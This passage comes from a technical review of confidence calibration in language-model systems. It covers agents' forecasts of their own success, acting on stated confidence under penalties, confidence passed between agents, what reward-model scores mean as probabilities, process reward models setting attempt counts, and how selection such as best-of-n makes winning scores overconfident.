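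The agents did not lower their forecasts enough as their prospects got worse. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's forecasts were 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high at the end. In the HotpotQA runs with the older Qwen model, forecasts went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth, so averaging over all steps cancels out much of the error.

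In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence that its current action was sound was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. A developer who checked only one of these could not have reliably inferred the other. Confidence in actions also gave little warning of errors. When the agents made their first error, their stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

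Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B for how well its stated confidence at each step predicted whether the whole attempt succeeded. Before training, the agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. On ALFWorld, training reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

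Much of that reduction came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and a constant forecast of 5.7% would have had an ECE near 0. There is modest evidence that the agent learned more than this. For the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

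Hathidara also separated two abilities that an ordinary AUROC combines. On ALFWorld, training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help a system decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but would be little help in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and try again. On a second set of text games, training did improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones during the first few steps.

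### Do models act on their own confidence?

Even well-calibrated confidence is useful only if something acts on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do so themselves, using a framework called RiskEval. The prompt told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. By the same reasoning as for the braking threshold, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least

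λ / (1 + λ).

This is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The researchers tested ten models on three benchmarks, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. But their decisions hardly changed either, and they answered almost every question even at penalties where they should mostly have abstained. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

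Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves instead of leaving the decision to the models. They counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. The table shows average scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided all scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

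| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, including the five not shown, but every score stayed below the 0 that a program would get by never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, probably because its confidence was so low that it answered almost nothing under the rule.

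The researchers emphasise that models fail to use their own estimates of uncertainty. On this test, the models' confidence was also far too high to use, which seems just as important. The rule is correct for calibrated probabilities, but it can't prevent bad decisions when a model states 95% confidence and is usually wrong.

Results were better under other conditions. With low penalties included, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.005 on the same exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which most of the models were much better calibrated, four of the ten models scored 0 or slightly more under the rule at penalties of 10 and above. Even a perfect model could score only 1/11, or 0.09, at a penalty of 10. The rule can also hurt an underconfident model. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model was right much more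 often than its average confidence of 81% implied.

All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond to penalties differently.

### When the score comes from a tool

An agent can also get a confidence score from another program, such as a classifier. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) presents a family of models for this purpose. They read a document, answer narrow questions about it, such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit, and return a probability for every option without generating text. One version chooses the next step for an agent that operates a web browser.

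On the developer's own benchmark of business documents, the smallest Beveridge model was right 93.0% of the time, and the best of five general language models was right 91.1% of the time. But a system that accepted only a model's most confident answers could automate 76% of decisions at 95% accuracy with Beveridge, and none with any of the general models. Jothi attributes this gap to how the general models report confidence.

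Tied scores could produce such a result. Suppose a model states 100% confidence on nine in ten documents and is right on 93% of those. No threshold can then select a group that is 95% accurate, because the most confident answers all have the same score. The comparison somewhat favours Beveridge, since the general models had to state their probabilities with reasoning switched off or set low. The benchmark consists of generated documents, so a company would need to check the 95% figure on its own documents.

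A tool may return several numbers that all look like confidence. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reproduces a response from one such tool, Laya, which was asked how far the service line is from the net in tennis. Laya classified the question as one with a numeric answer and gave that option a probability of 0.9659. The same response contained a `confidence` of 0.8872, an `answer_confidence` of 0.9659 and an `act_probability` of 1.0. If a wrong classification did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold for acting would be 0.91. An agent would then act if it used the option's probability but abstain if it used `confidence`.

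There seems to be no controlled study yet that compares what an agent does when it receives the same classification with and without such a score. The closest evidence comes from agents that send scores to each other.

### Confidence passed between agents

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in pairs. The first agent reports an answer and a probability that it is correct, and the second uses the report to finish the task. In some tests, the second agent continues a search the first had begun, or merges reports from two agents. In others, it reviews a complete solution to a logic or mathematics problem.

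The system computes the first agent's confidence from token logits instead of having the agent write it as text. After the agent writes an analysis of how reliable its answer is, the system takes the logits of two designated tokens, H and L, and computes σ(z_H − z_L), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training can adjust this number directly with the log loss. When the researchers used stated confidence instead, accuracy in the continued search fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. On logic problems, the first agent's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

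To test whether the second agent used the confidence number, the researchers marked it as unavailable or replaced it with a random one. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, and its last row shows a separate system trained without any exchange of confidence.

| What the second agent received | Continued search | Merged reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
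| The first agent's confidence | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| "Unavailable" | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| A random number | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| No confidence, in training or use | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |

The second agent clearly relied on the score when searching, and it searched more when the score was low. When the score was hidden, its performance in the continued search fell by nine points, but this drop probably overstates the score's value because the agent had been trained to depend on it.

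In the reviews, the second agent could judge the solution for itself, and a missing score made little difference, lowering accuracy in mathematics by 1.3 points. A random score lowered it by 5.6 points. For an agent that has learned to trust a score, a wrong value can therefore be worse than one marked "unavailable". If a system loses its calibration after a model upgrade, it may be better to withhold the score than to keep sending it.

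Fan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from another experiment, but the evidence there is weaker. Removing the calibration loss lowered accuracy with merged reports to 51.8%, below that of the system with no confidence scores. They infer that an uncalibrated signal can be more misleading than no signal. But they removed the loss only from the second agent's training, so the scores it received were still calibrated.

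On questions that required a longer chain of four linked searches, the system's final confidence was a slightly worse forecast than a constant would have been. The system was right 20.2% of the time and its final confidence had a Brier score of 0.174, while a constant forecast of 20.2% would have scored 0.161. The same kind of system without confidence scored far worse, at 0.674. The final confidence still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, so it could help choose which answers to check.

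Rechecking low-confidence answers may not improve accuracy much. When the researchers reran the least confident fifth of answers from the two-agent search, overall accuracy rose by only 0.74 percentage points, while rerunning a random fifth lowered it by 0.17. The score identified where errors were likely, but the same agents seldom corrected them on a second attempt.

Many systems pass numbers between agents without such training. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), each debater's prompt includes the statement that its score from 0 to 100 "represents the likelihood of your answer being accurate". In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central fact-checking agent receives verdicts from its peers, each with a number p between 0 and 1, and must provide a "calibrated confidence" of its own. An instruction can't make a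 number calibrated. The list of fields also doesn't specify whether p is the chance that the claim is true or that the verdict is right. A verdict of "false" with p = 0.9 could therefore mean a 90% chance that the claim is true or a 90% chance that it is false.

Even if every agent were well calibrated, the system would still need a sound way to use their stated confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore each other's confidence or revise their views wrongly because of it, so it trains them both to express confidence and to use it. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) instead uses a separate rule to combine two agents' answers and confidences, from before and after a debate, into a single answer and confidence.

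Any such rule must avoid counting agents that repeat each other as independent evidence, just as a map must avoid counting near-identical views of one chair that way. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether each agent would have voted the same way without seeing its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed.

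## Are reward model scores probabilities of anything?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. The score, called a reward, can be any real number, such as −3.2 or 14. A single reward is usually not the probability of anything, but the difference between two rewards may correspond to a probability because of how developers usually train these models.

They show labellers two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and record which one each labeller prefers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a positive strength θ, and that the odds of a labeller preferring A to B are θ_A / θ_B. The probability of preferring A is then θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B). A neural network can output negative numbers, so it predicts the logarithm of the strength, r = ln θ, and this is the reward. Substituting e^r for θ and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

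P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the sigmoid function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the same formula follows if each answer's perceived quality is its reward plus random noise of a particular shape (a Gumbel distribution), and labellers pick whichever answer seems better.

Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is the log loss again. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ of the reward difference would therefore equal the true preference probability, provided labellers choose as Bradley-Terry assumes.

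### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same prompt 2, 1 and −1, and a second model scores each answer 5 points higher.

| Answer | Reward, first model | Sigmoid of reward | Reward, second model | Sigmoid of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.999 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.998 |
| C | −1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.982 |

Both models imply that labellers prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 73%, B to C with probability σ(2) = 88%, and A to C with probability σ(3) = 95%. The added constant cancels in every difference, so both models have the same training loss on any preference data.

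The sigmoid of a single reward is the chance that the answer beats one whose reward is 0, and the constant determines which answer that is. A filter that released every answer with a sigmoid above 0.9 would release none of the first model's answers and all of the second's, although the two models give the same result for every comparison. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A poem with a reward of 2 therefore isn't necessarily a better answer than a reply to a tax question with a reward of 1.

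Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the probabilities. Doubling the first model's rewards would raise its predicted chance that labellers prefer A to B from 73% to 88%. A model can be calibrated only if the differences between its rewards have the right scale.

Even correctly scaled rewards may not give accurate preference probabilities, because the Bradley-Terry model gets the odds of A over C by multiplying the odds of A over B and B over C. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, a model that matches both rates must predict that they prefer A to C 95% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no three rewards can match all three preferences.

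### Preferred by whom?

σ(r_A − r_B) estimates the probability that a labeller like those who supplied the training data would pick A when shown both answers to the prompt, not the probability that A is correct or safe. If two answers to an arithmetic problem are both wrong but one has a more convincing explanation, a calibrated model could rightly give that one a 90% chance of being preferred.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how preference and safety can differ. The researchers trained reward models on about 186,000 chatbot responses from real conversations, using another language model to judge each user's satisfaction from their next message. Users often reacted badly when the chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request, so the researchers corrected about 572 labels where a justified refusal had received negative feedback. In test cases where refusing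 was right, the smaller of their two models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with this correction and 28.5% without it. The uncorrected labels may have accurately recorded how users felt, but a model trained on them would have been unreliable for deciding which requests to refuse.

### How well do preference probabilities hold up?

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to choosing the best of several answers. Each answer's probability of being the favourite is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, which is a softmax of the rewards. For the three rewards above, the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

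In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested such probabilities for the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used the benchmark's prompts that have four answers, one of them correct, and left out a category of prompts with several correct answers. For each prompt, they converted a model's four rewards into four probabilities. They pooled these over all prompts and computed the ECE with ten bins.

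Better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is less closely related to quality in the last two because one small error can make an entire answer wrong.

The study reports errors for only the ten best-calibrated models, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a typical reward model is. The test is lenient in one way: a model that always gave each of the four answers 25% would have an ECE of 0, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one answer is correct. It is also harsh in one way. The benchmark checks which answer is correct, while Bradley-Terry training teaches a model which answer labellers prefer, so a model could predict its labellers perfectly and still do badly.

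The formula in the study's appendix also has a problem, because it divides each reward by the sum of the rewards without taking exponentials. For the three rewards above, it would give C a probability of −0.5, so it is presumably an error in the text and not what the researchers computed.

Thies and colleagues also prove that calibrated pairwise preferences do not guarantee calibrated probabilities for whole rankings or for favourites. In an example based on one of theirs, a third of labellers rank three answers from shortest to longest, a third rank them from longest to shortest, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50–50, so equal rewards for all three answers give calibrated pairwise preferences. From those rewards, the Plackett-Luce model gives each answer a 1/3 chance of being the favourite, but only 1/6 of labellers favour the medium-length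 answer.

### Scores that have a meaning on their own

Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward, against 8.81% for the established reward model ArmoRM. They tested WildReward on pairs of answers from one part of the RM-Bench benchmark. They converted the difference d between a pair's scores into a confidence, σ(a × d + b), fitting the constants a and b on half of the data and measuring the 2.76% on the other half.

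This result applies to the rescaled differences, not to WildReward's output scores. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the result is close to the best case for such a correction, and a new kind of prompt might need different constants. The differences still contain useful information. When the researchers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy rose to 87%. The larger WildReward model's accuracy on all the pairs was 78.4%.

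WildReward's individual scores also mean more than Bradley-Terry rewards do. The researchers sorted users' reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained the model to predict the probabilities that a reaction is above levels 1, 2 and 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. It therefore has a fixed scale, but like detector scores that predict overlap, it is an expected value, not a probability.

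To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues used 948 responses that had received positive or negative feedback. WildReward separated the two groups much better than several Bradley-Terry models did, as one would expect, since those models never had to compare answers to different prompts. But the labels came from the same procedure that produced WildReward's training data, which probably gave it an advantage.

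*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Its developers trained one version on preferences alone and another with extra labels that marked answers as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). They compared the probabilities of these three tiers with labels checked by GPT-4o and by people. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for the underlying language model before this training, 10.6% after training on preferences alone, and 5.2% with the extra labels. A single answer can have a probability here because the event is that the answer belongs to a given tier. The comparison does not include a Bradley-Terry model, which would have no tiers to test.

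### When a score is supposed to be a chance of success

A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning chain, and developers often read its output as the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines this chance as the probability that a particular language model, continuing from the steps so far, will reach a correct answer.

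The probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on which language model continues it, but a process reward model's input usually doesn't include this information. A half-finished proof might lead to a correct answer 90% of the time with a strong model and 20% with a weak one. The process reward model gives the same score in both cases because the text is the same, so the score can't match both probabilities.

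To estimate the true chances, Park and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to each problem. After every step of every solution, the same model wrote eight new continuations, and the share that reached the right answer was the estimate. Each estimate is rough, because if the true chance is 5%, all eight continuations will fail about two times in three. But errors like this largely average out over many steps.

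They did this with six small open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and the much harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The main process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored best among small open models on a benchmark for process reward models. The table shows its ECE for three of the six generating models, before and after the repair described below.

| Generating model | Problems | ECE, original scores | ECE, repaired scores |
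|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AIME | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error on AIME came from overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, scores that were too high contributed 0.402 of the 0.414 mean squared error.

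The lowest ECE in the table, 0.004, is the least informative. Llama-3.2-1B solves an AIME problem in 0.4% of attempts, so a score that was always close to 0 would have an equally low ECE. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few cases it contains. On AIME, this error was still between 0.13 and 0.40 after the repair, so some of the less common scores remained far from the observed success rates.

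### How many more attempts?

These scores matter for deciding how many times a model should try a problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to be at least a target C, (1 − p)^n must be at most 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

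n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a target of 99%, the rule requires 2 attempts if p is 0.9, 7 if it is 0.5, 21 if it is 0.2 and 90 if it is 0.05.

If a process reward model outputs 0.9, the system makes two attempts and stops. The table shows what this achieves at different true success rates.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct answer in 2 attempts | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
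| 0.90 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 7 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 21 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 90 |

Park and colleagues saw this failure in practice. They scored each question before the model had written any steps, then applied the rule to that score with a target of 99% and a limit of 64 attempts. The next table shows accuracy on MATH500, with the average number of attempts in brackets. The system always used the original scores to pick the final answer, so the last two columns differ only in how it set the number of attempts.

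| Generating model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Number set by original scores | Number set by repaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (40.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.0) | 62.2% (23.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15.0) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20.1) |

The original scores were so high that the system almost always stopped after one attempt, whichever model generated the answer, even though Qwen-2.5-7B was more than three times as likely as Llama-3.2-1B to solve a problem on the first try. Yet the same scores ranked answers well enough that using them to choose among 64 answers doubled Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy.

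Other process reward models had less extreme original scores. With the original scores from one called Shepherd, the system made about 5.5 attempts per problem on MATH500, and Qwen-2.5-7B was right 84.4% of the time. With recalibrated scores, the system made 6.7 attempts and accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.5%. Recalibration did help the weakest model, whose accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.3% with about 41 attempts.

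The rule can also control a search in progress. Suppose a system has eight partial solutions and the least promising has a 20% chance of success. The system needs 21 attempts in total, so it can write three continuations of each partial solution. With repaired scores, such searches on MATH500 used between 33% and 99% of the full budget, usually with similar or better accuracy. Park and colleagues ran each search only once, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

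### Why a calibrated average is not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead this rule to stop too early. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.5 to a group of problems, and the language model solves half of them on 95% of attempts and the other half on 5%. The score is right on average, so the rule allows seven attempts per problem. The easier problems will almost certainly be solved, but each harder one has only a 30% chance, so the overall success rate is 65% instead of the 99% implied by a score of 0.5. Extra attempts would help most on the harder problems, but the average score doesn't distinguish them from the easier ones.

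Park and colleagues therefore train the process reward model to output quantiles of the success rate. The true rate should fall below the 10% quantile in only 10% of cases. To teach the model the β quantile, training penalizes it by β for each unit its prediction is too low and by 1 − β for each unit it is too high. For the 10% quantile, an overestimate is therefore penalized nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. Raising a prediction slightly lowers the penalty by β per unit when the true rate is above it and raises the penalty by 1 − β per unit when the true rate is below it. On average, these changes cancel when the true rate has probability β of being below the prediction, which makes the prediction the β quantile.

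They fine-tuned a small share of the model's weights on solutions to 500 training problems, with outputs for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The ECEs in the earlier table are for the 50% quantile, while the 10% quantile sets the number of attempts. If the 10% quantile is accurate, the rule reaches its 99% target on at least 90% of problems, so the overall chance of producing a correct answer is at least 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%. This assumes no limit on the number of attempts. The system must also select a correct answer when it has one, and selecting by score can introduce errors.

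Standard recalibration methods, which use only the score, generally did worse than the fine-tuned model on AIME. The fine-tuned model also takes the problem as input, so its estimate can be lower for a hard problem than for an easy one with the same original score.

The rule also ignores how much compute each attempt takes, which calibration can't fix. With the repaired scores, it gave Llama-3.2-1B all 64 attempts on every AIME problem, and the model solved 1.7% of the problems. If an attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 64 attempts raise the chance of a correct answer only to about 6%. It may be more sensible to give up or use a stronger model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the most attempts to the hardest problems is optimistic.

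### Does the repair carry over?

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of possible success rates instead of a few quantiles. This avoids a fault of ordinary quantile regression, which can give a 60% quantile lower than the 50% quantile. The method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. With a single variable, this mapping preserves the order of the values, so a higher quantile always has a higher value. A neural network learns the mapping from the process reward model's internal activations.

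The system then averages the chance of success over the whole distribution and makes the smallest number of attempts that reaches the target. For the problems that were half easy and half hard, the easy half contributes almost exactly 0.5, so 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^n) must be at least 0.99. This requires 77 attempts. A rule based on the 10% quantile, which is 0.05 here, would require 90.

Ma and colleagues fitted their method on MATH problems and tested it on AIME without refitting it. The table gives the ECE on AIME for two process reward models.

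| Process reward model | Generating model | Original scores | Quantile regression | Distributional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.088 |
| Qwen | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
| Qwen | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Shepherd | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.295 | 0.478 | 0.148 |
| Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Shepherd | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.220 | 0.444 | 0.550 |

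With the Qwen process reward model, the distributional method reduced the error for all six generating models, but the error was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of them. An average error of 30 percentage points is far too large for a score to be used as a probability. The one low error is again for Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never succeeds. With Shepherd, the method made calibration on AIME worse on average. The researchers explain that the method can't recover a meaningful estimate when the original model's signals are unreliable.

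Ma and colleagues' quantile regression results are much worse than Park and colleagues', but the two studies are hard to compare. For this comparison, Ma and colleagues trained only a single layer on the process reward model's activations, without fine-tuning the model itself. Their error for the original scores is also higher, at 0.770 for R1-Qwen-7B against 0.508 in the earlier study. Their results on MATH500 look better, with errors of 0.03 to 0.24 for the distributional method, but these include problems they had used to fit it.

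Neither study reports testing a correction fitted for one generating model on another. Ma and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each generating model, and sharing one would probably fail. Suppose a developer fits a correction for Qwen-2.5-7B, which solves about 80% of MATH500 problems per attempt, then switches to Llama-3.2-1B, which solves about 23%. For a typical problem, the corrected score would still be 0.8 and the rule would still set three attempts, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 54% instead of 99%. A developer who changes the language model should therefore collect new continuations and refit the correction, even if the process reward model and the problems stay the same.

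## What happens when search, training or an attacker pushes scores up?

Developers usually measure calibration on cases that were not selected by score, such as every answer a model gave on a test set. But downstream modules often compare several outputs and act on the one with the highest score. The chosen outputs can be much less reliable than their scores suggest, even if the scores were calibrated before selection.

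Suppose a system can use either of two options, A and B, and that half of its cases are easy and half are hard.

| Cases | A's score | A succeeds | B's score | B succeeds | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 | 80% | B |
| Hard | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2 | 20% | A |

Both options are calibrated. A always scores 0.5 and succeeds in half of all cases, and B's score matches its success rate in both kinds of case. But a system that picks the higher score uses A only in hard cases, where A still scores 0.5 but succeeds 20% of the time. The winning scores average 0.65, while the chosen options succeed 50% of the time.

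Here the choice between A and B does no harm, because they are equally good in every case. The harm comes when something else relies on the winning score. For example, if the system should ask a person for help whenever the chance of success is below 40%, it would ask in every hard case using B's score alone, but in none of them using the winning score of 0.5.

Choosing the higher score can also make results worse. If A succeeded in 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, its score of 0.5 would still be calibrated, but taking the higher score would succeed 45% of the time, compared with 50% for always using A or always using B. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports two tests in which following the most confident of several agents was 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points less accurate than picking an agent at random. This happened because raw confidence ranked the answers badly.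 According to the paper, correcting the scale of a score can't create a missing signal.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe a similar problem in decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* shows that people who trust value estimates as given and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three projects are each worth exactly 0, and the estimate for each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With 30 projects the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

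The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen is then often the best one. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) correct the shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

These estimates are unbiased, because the estimates for a project of a given value average to that value. But they are not calibrated, because the projects with a given estimate don't have true values that average to that estimate. Here, a project with an estimate of 2 is worth 0. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how such values usually vary. The correction is only as accurate as the prior. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 2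 should become 1.

Options A and B show that calibrating each estimate separately is not always enough. The curse disappears if each estimate equals the option's expected value given all the estimates the chooser sees. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option won adds no information about its value. A's score fails this condition because B's score shows whether the case is hard. To meet it, A's score would have to be 0.2 whenever B's is.

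Separate calibration would be enough if B's score carried no information about A. But AI systems often choose among several answers to one question or several plans for one scene, and a hard question makes all its answers less likely to be correct.

Accepting a candidate only if its score passes a threshold is also a form of selection, even when there is only one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that does harm e, measured with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also e. The change looks like an improvement only if the error is greater than e, and in those cases the error averages about 1.53e. If accepted, the change therefore appears, on average, to gain about 0.53e when it actually loses e.

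### The best of 32 answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. The score may come from a reward model or from a verifier model, which estimates whether an answer is right.

Suppose a language model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest. A verifier gives 0.9 to every right answer and to one in nine wrong answers, and gives 0 to the others. When the model produces one answer per problem, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right, so the verifier is calibrated. Now suppose the model produces 32 answers per problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the verifier's errors are independent, about 98% of the unsolved problems have at least one wrong answer that scores 0.9, so only 51% of the returned answers with that score are right.

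In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in verifiers developed by their company, StartLux. Among single answers that one verifier gave a confidence of 80 to 90%, 92% were right. When the system chose the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the chosen answers in that range were right. Selection alone changed the verifier from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

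The competing answers' scores explain much of this, as B's score did for A. Zhuang and colleagues divided problems into three groups by the average score of the competing answers. Answers that scored 0.8 to 0.9 were right 75.6% of the time in the group with the lowest averages and 98.3% in the group with the highest.

Recalibrating the verifiers on single answers did not prevent overconfidence. With 16 candidates, the scores of the chosen answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. The overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

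Zhuang and colleagues also tested certificates, which guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 5% of answers scoring above a threshold are wrong. For each pair of models, they used labelled single answers to find the threshold. When they applied these thresholds to the best of 16 answers, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs. The rate stayed at or below 5% in every pair when they found the thresholds using answers chosen this way. A certificate therefore has to specify how many candidates the system compares, and a developer who raises that number from 16 to 64 needs a new certificate.

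Routing is also a form of selection. One StartLux model answers immediately when its confidence is high and otherwise reasons first, so difficult cases are overrepresented among the answers it gives after reasoning. On a set of hard decisions in Chinese, 27.9% of the accepted answers that followed reasoning were wrong, compared with a target error rate of 5%.

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that such certificates can also hold when most of the thresholds issued have error rates above the target. A typical procedure either issues a threshold or abstains, and guarantees at most a 10% chance of issuing one whose error rate is above the target. Because abstentions count as successes, a procedure that issues a threshold for only one in ten calibration samples would meet this guarantee even if every threshold it issued were wrong. In one simulation, the procedure issued thresholds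 for 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds had error rates above the target, though usually not by much.

Selecting answers by score pushes the error rate further above the target. When Balaji chose the answer the verifier scored highest out of 32, the error rate among accepted answers reached 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where the procedure issued thresholds. The overall failure rate stayed below 10% because the procedure often abstained. An operator should therefore check both how often the procedure issues a threshold and how often those thresholds fail.

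### When more search gives worse answers

Selection can make scores misleading without making the answers worse. Best-of-n sampling usually helps if right answers tend to score higher. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that it can do harm when there are many candidates, because the result then depends only on the extreme upper ends of the score distributions.

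Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong ones. About 70% of the answers that score above 1.5 are right, but only about 2% of those that score above 3 are. About one answer in 1,450 scores above 3, so a system that picks the highest-scoring of 20 answers will often do well, while one that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 will nearly always return a wrong answer.

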